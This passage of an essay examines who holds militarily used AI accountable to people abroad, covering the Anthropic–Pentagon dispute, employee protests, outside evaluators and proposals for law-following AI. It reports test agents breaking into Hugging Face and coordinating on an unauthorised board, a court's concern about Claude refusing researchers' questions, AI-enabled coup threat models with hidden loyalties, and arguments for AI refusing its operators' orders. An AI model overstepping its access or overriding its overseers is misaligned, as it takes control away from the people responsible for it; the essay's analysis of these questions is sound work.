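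Hegseth objected that the company wanted a veto over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces did, "not unelected tech executives". An under secretary, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception to one of the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If he was right, the two sides disagreed more about who could restrict the military than about what it should do.

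Hegseth's complaint resembles *The Economist*'s question about who elected Oxfam. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued that those "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war. This argument follows the delegation model of accountability and is a serious objection to letting a company overrule an elected government, but it does not help people abroad, who elected neither Hegseth nor Amodei.

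### The government's response

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. In early March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement and gave its staff and contractors 180 days to stop using Claude in its work, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

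Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not fit one statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that on 4 March, two days after writing a memorandum that called the company hostile, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

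On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second statute covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it does not require malicious intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

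The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018, and Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear this case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

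Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government. She left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon may be able to exclude a would-be surrogate that refuses to remove a limit on how its technology is used, even if it could not punish the company for defending that limit in a newspaper.

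### Whom Anthropic's limits protected

Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans. The company's terms for the Pentagon explicitly allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Amodei supported "lawful foreign intelligence", and American law gives foreigners abroad little protection against surveillance. The limit would not have stopped an agency from using Claude to search a Yemeni village's phone calls.

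The company's supporters mostly argued about Americans too. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to mass surveillance of "US persons", a legal term for citizens, permanent residents and some organisations. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, warned the appeals court about the dangers of using AI for domestic surveillance. These groups had good reason to rely on the rights that American judges were most likely to recognise, but doing so left foreigners out of the argument.

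The limit on autonomous weapons would have done more for outsiders, since such weapons would presumably be used mostly against foreigners. But Amodei's main reason for the limit was reliability, and he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The limit could therefore disappear once the weapons worked well. It also did not cover a system that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer only glances at them.

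Both limits were conditions set in advance, more like checks than accountability. Anthropic was not judging how the military had treated anyone, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic could not have investigated such an operation for the people affected, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or enforce its limits technically.

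Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down either, so its practical sanction is to withhold the next model. That sanction is weaker if other companies have models as good. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model useful for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

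Retaliation did not ruin Anthropic. The company said that losing Pentagon-related business could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul. Smaller suppliers might not survive a similar ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors that rely on Claude also face legal risk and disruption. This gives them a reason to choose a less controversial model.

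An AI-superior state might depend on one company much more than the Pentagon depends on Anthropic today. That company could do enormous damage by refusing to cooperate, but the state would also have a stronger reason to force it to cooperate or take it over. EFF argues that Congress should write limits on surveillance into law rather than leave them to private contract negotiations. A law would be harder for one official to remove, but it would be an improvement for outsiders only if Congress protected them as well as Americans.

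### Staff who refuse

A company's employees may refuse work that its managers have accepted. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which Google was helping to analyse drone footage with AI. Around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it promised not to build AI for weapons.

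The employees changed Google's conduct more than that of the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other companies. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. The employees had mainly objected to their company taking part in war, and there is no sign that they asked people living under American drones what they wanted. Even so, both groups had an interest in keeping unreliable AI out of targeting.

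Google's managers were less tolerant in 2024, when they dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Even so, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached in February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for similar limits on the military use of Google's models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The following month, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They were backing a competitor, which suggests they were not simply defending their employers' business.

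The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* was about the speed of AI development. Slower development could help outsiders by giving foreign governments more time to prepare and keeping any one state from gaining a decisive lead. It would not by itself make the United States answer for harm it had already done abroad. Staff who wanted that would have to demand something more specific, such as a Pentagon investigation of a strike, and refuse to work on targeting systems until it happened.

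Employees have leverage because their employers need them, and AI companies now need them less for some tasks. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the 26 per cent figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

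Even when AI writes most of the code, people still decide what to build and check whether the code is any good. Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks on which AI agents spent four to eight hours needed human help. A walkout would therefore still hurt either company. The danger for staff is that the companies may need fewer of them each year.

Their leverage could fall quickly. Suppose a company employs 1,200 engineers and a military project needs 1,000 of them. If 300 refuse, only 900 remain and the project stops. If AI then reduces the number needed to 100, the project can continue even if 1,000 engineers refuse. The managers need only 100 willing engineers, and they can choose them for loyalty.

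Staff may keep their influence longer at the information stage, because a single person can reveal a secret. An engineer could leak the kind of targeting criteria that the Yemenis in the Ramstein case would have needed. But she would risk prison if the material was classified. A project run by fewer people also has fewer potential leakers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to soldiers and officials in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might seize power without them. The three authors are particularly worried about AI systems loyal to one leader, including systems whose loyalty is hidden, and about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

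Their subject is power at home, but a government would have to replace far fewer people to harm foreigners. It could keep its judges, police and most of its army, and automate only the teams that choose and attack targets abroad.

Those teams have occasionally protected outsiders. During the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and villagers. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers, and he got several people out alive. Most of the other soldiers there did not intervene, so this is weak evidence that people can be relied on to refuse. But in an operation without soldiers, nobody present could do what Thompson did, unless the machines could refuse.

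### Outside evaluators and auditors

Some outsiders already have limited access to what happens inside AI companies. METR, an American non-profit, tests advanced models, mainly to find out whether they could cause severe harm. Companies take part voluntarily. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. An outside organisation could hardly have learned this without OpenAI's cooperation.

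This access can come with conditions. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI had required its communications and legal staff to approve the text before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had removed anything. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, METR cannot impose sanctions of its own and could lose its access if a company disliked its findings.

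Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could study models that it never releases and notice problems that a short test would miss. They would still see little of what the military does, because if Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, neither can an evaluator in its offices.

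Later that month President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could help outsiders by publicly reporting a serious fault in a model that the military also uses, but the government that appoints the overseer would have little reason to encourage this.

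The accord's reported commitments and the pledge to admit evaluators deal with whether companies keep their models under control. None of them is a duty to people abroad. A model could pass every test of that control and still help the United States kill the wrong people in Yemen by doing exactly what the military asked.

A mandate that served outsiders would have to cover the government's use of AI as well as the companies' models. Evaluators with security clearance could measure how often a targeting system mistook civilians for fighters, check strikes that NGOs had reported, and publish the results without revealing military secrets. People abroad would need a way to send evidence to the evaluators. The state could still withdraw the evaluators' clearance, so Congress would have to protect their access by law.

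### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials and soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order, developers could try to make the AI refuse such orders. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for tell them not to. They warn that governments could otherwise acquire "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law for whoever controls them.

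They suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as persons. They think this matters most in government, where an agent might exercise powers such as arrest or surveillance. A government could be required to show that its agents follow the law before it gives them such work.

An AI system could sanction the state by refusing an order, such as one to plan a strike on a wedding. If every copy had the same training, the military could not simply give the job to a more obedient one. Threats of dismissal or prison would not deter the system either. Like Anthropic's limits, refusal would act mainly as a check, because it comes before the harm. But the system could also keep a record of the order, which would help investigators hold the state accountable afterwards.

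How well this served outsiders would depend on which laws the system followed. International humanitarian law protects civilians whatever their nationality, so a system trained to obey it would protect a Yemeni villager better than Anthropic's surveillance limit did. A system trained to obey only American surveillance law could still collect that villager's calls. The state or the developer would choose the laws, and the villager would have no say.

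Somebody must also decide what the law means. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that interrogators could waterboard prisoners without committing torture. An AI system that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted that advice. One that ignored them might misunderstand the law and refuse lawful orders, which could get people killed during a battle. Developers could tell the system to follow court rulings instead, but American courts have declined to rule on drone strikes such as the one on Khashamir.

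The appeals court in Washington has made model refusals riskier for developers. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted that the Pentagon could worry that Claude would fail to cooperate during an operation, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. That agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. If a model refused a use as unlawful and the Pentagon disagreed, the Pentagon could call the refusal a supply-chain risk and buy a different model. In principle, it should not object to a model that refuses unlawful uses, since it says it wants AI only for lawful ones.

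A state with its own model would not need to change supplier. It could retrain the model to stop refusing, and people outside might not notice. A statute could require outside evaluators to test every new version, with judges to settle disputes about the law. But the protection would again depend on legislators who answer to American voters and on judges who may not hear a foreigner's case. The evaluators would also need access to the military's classified systems to check that the model in use was the one they had tested.
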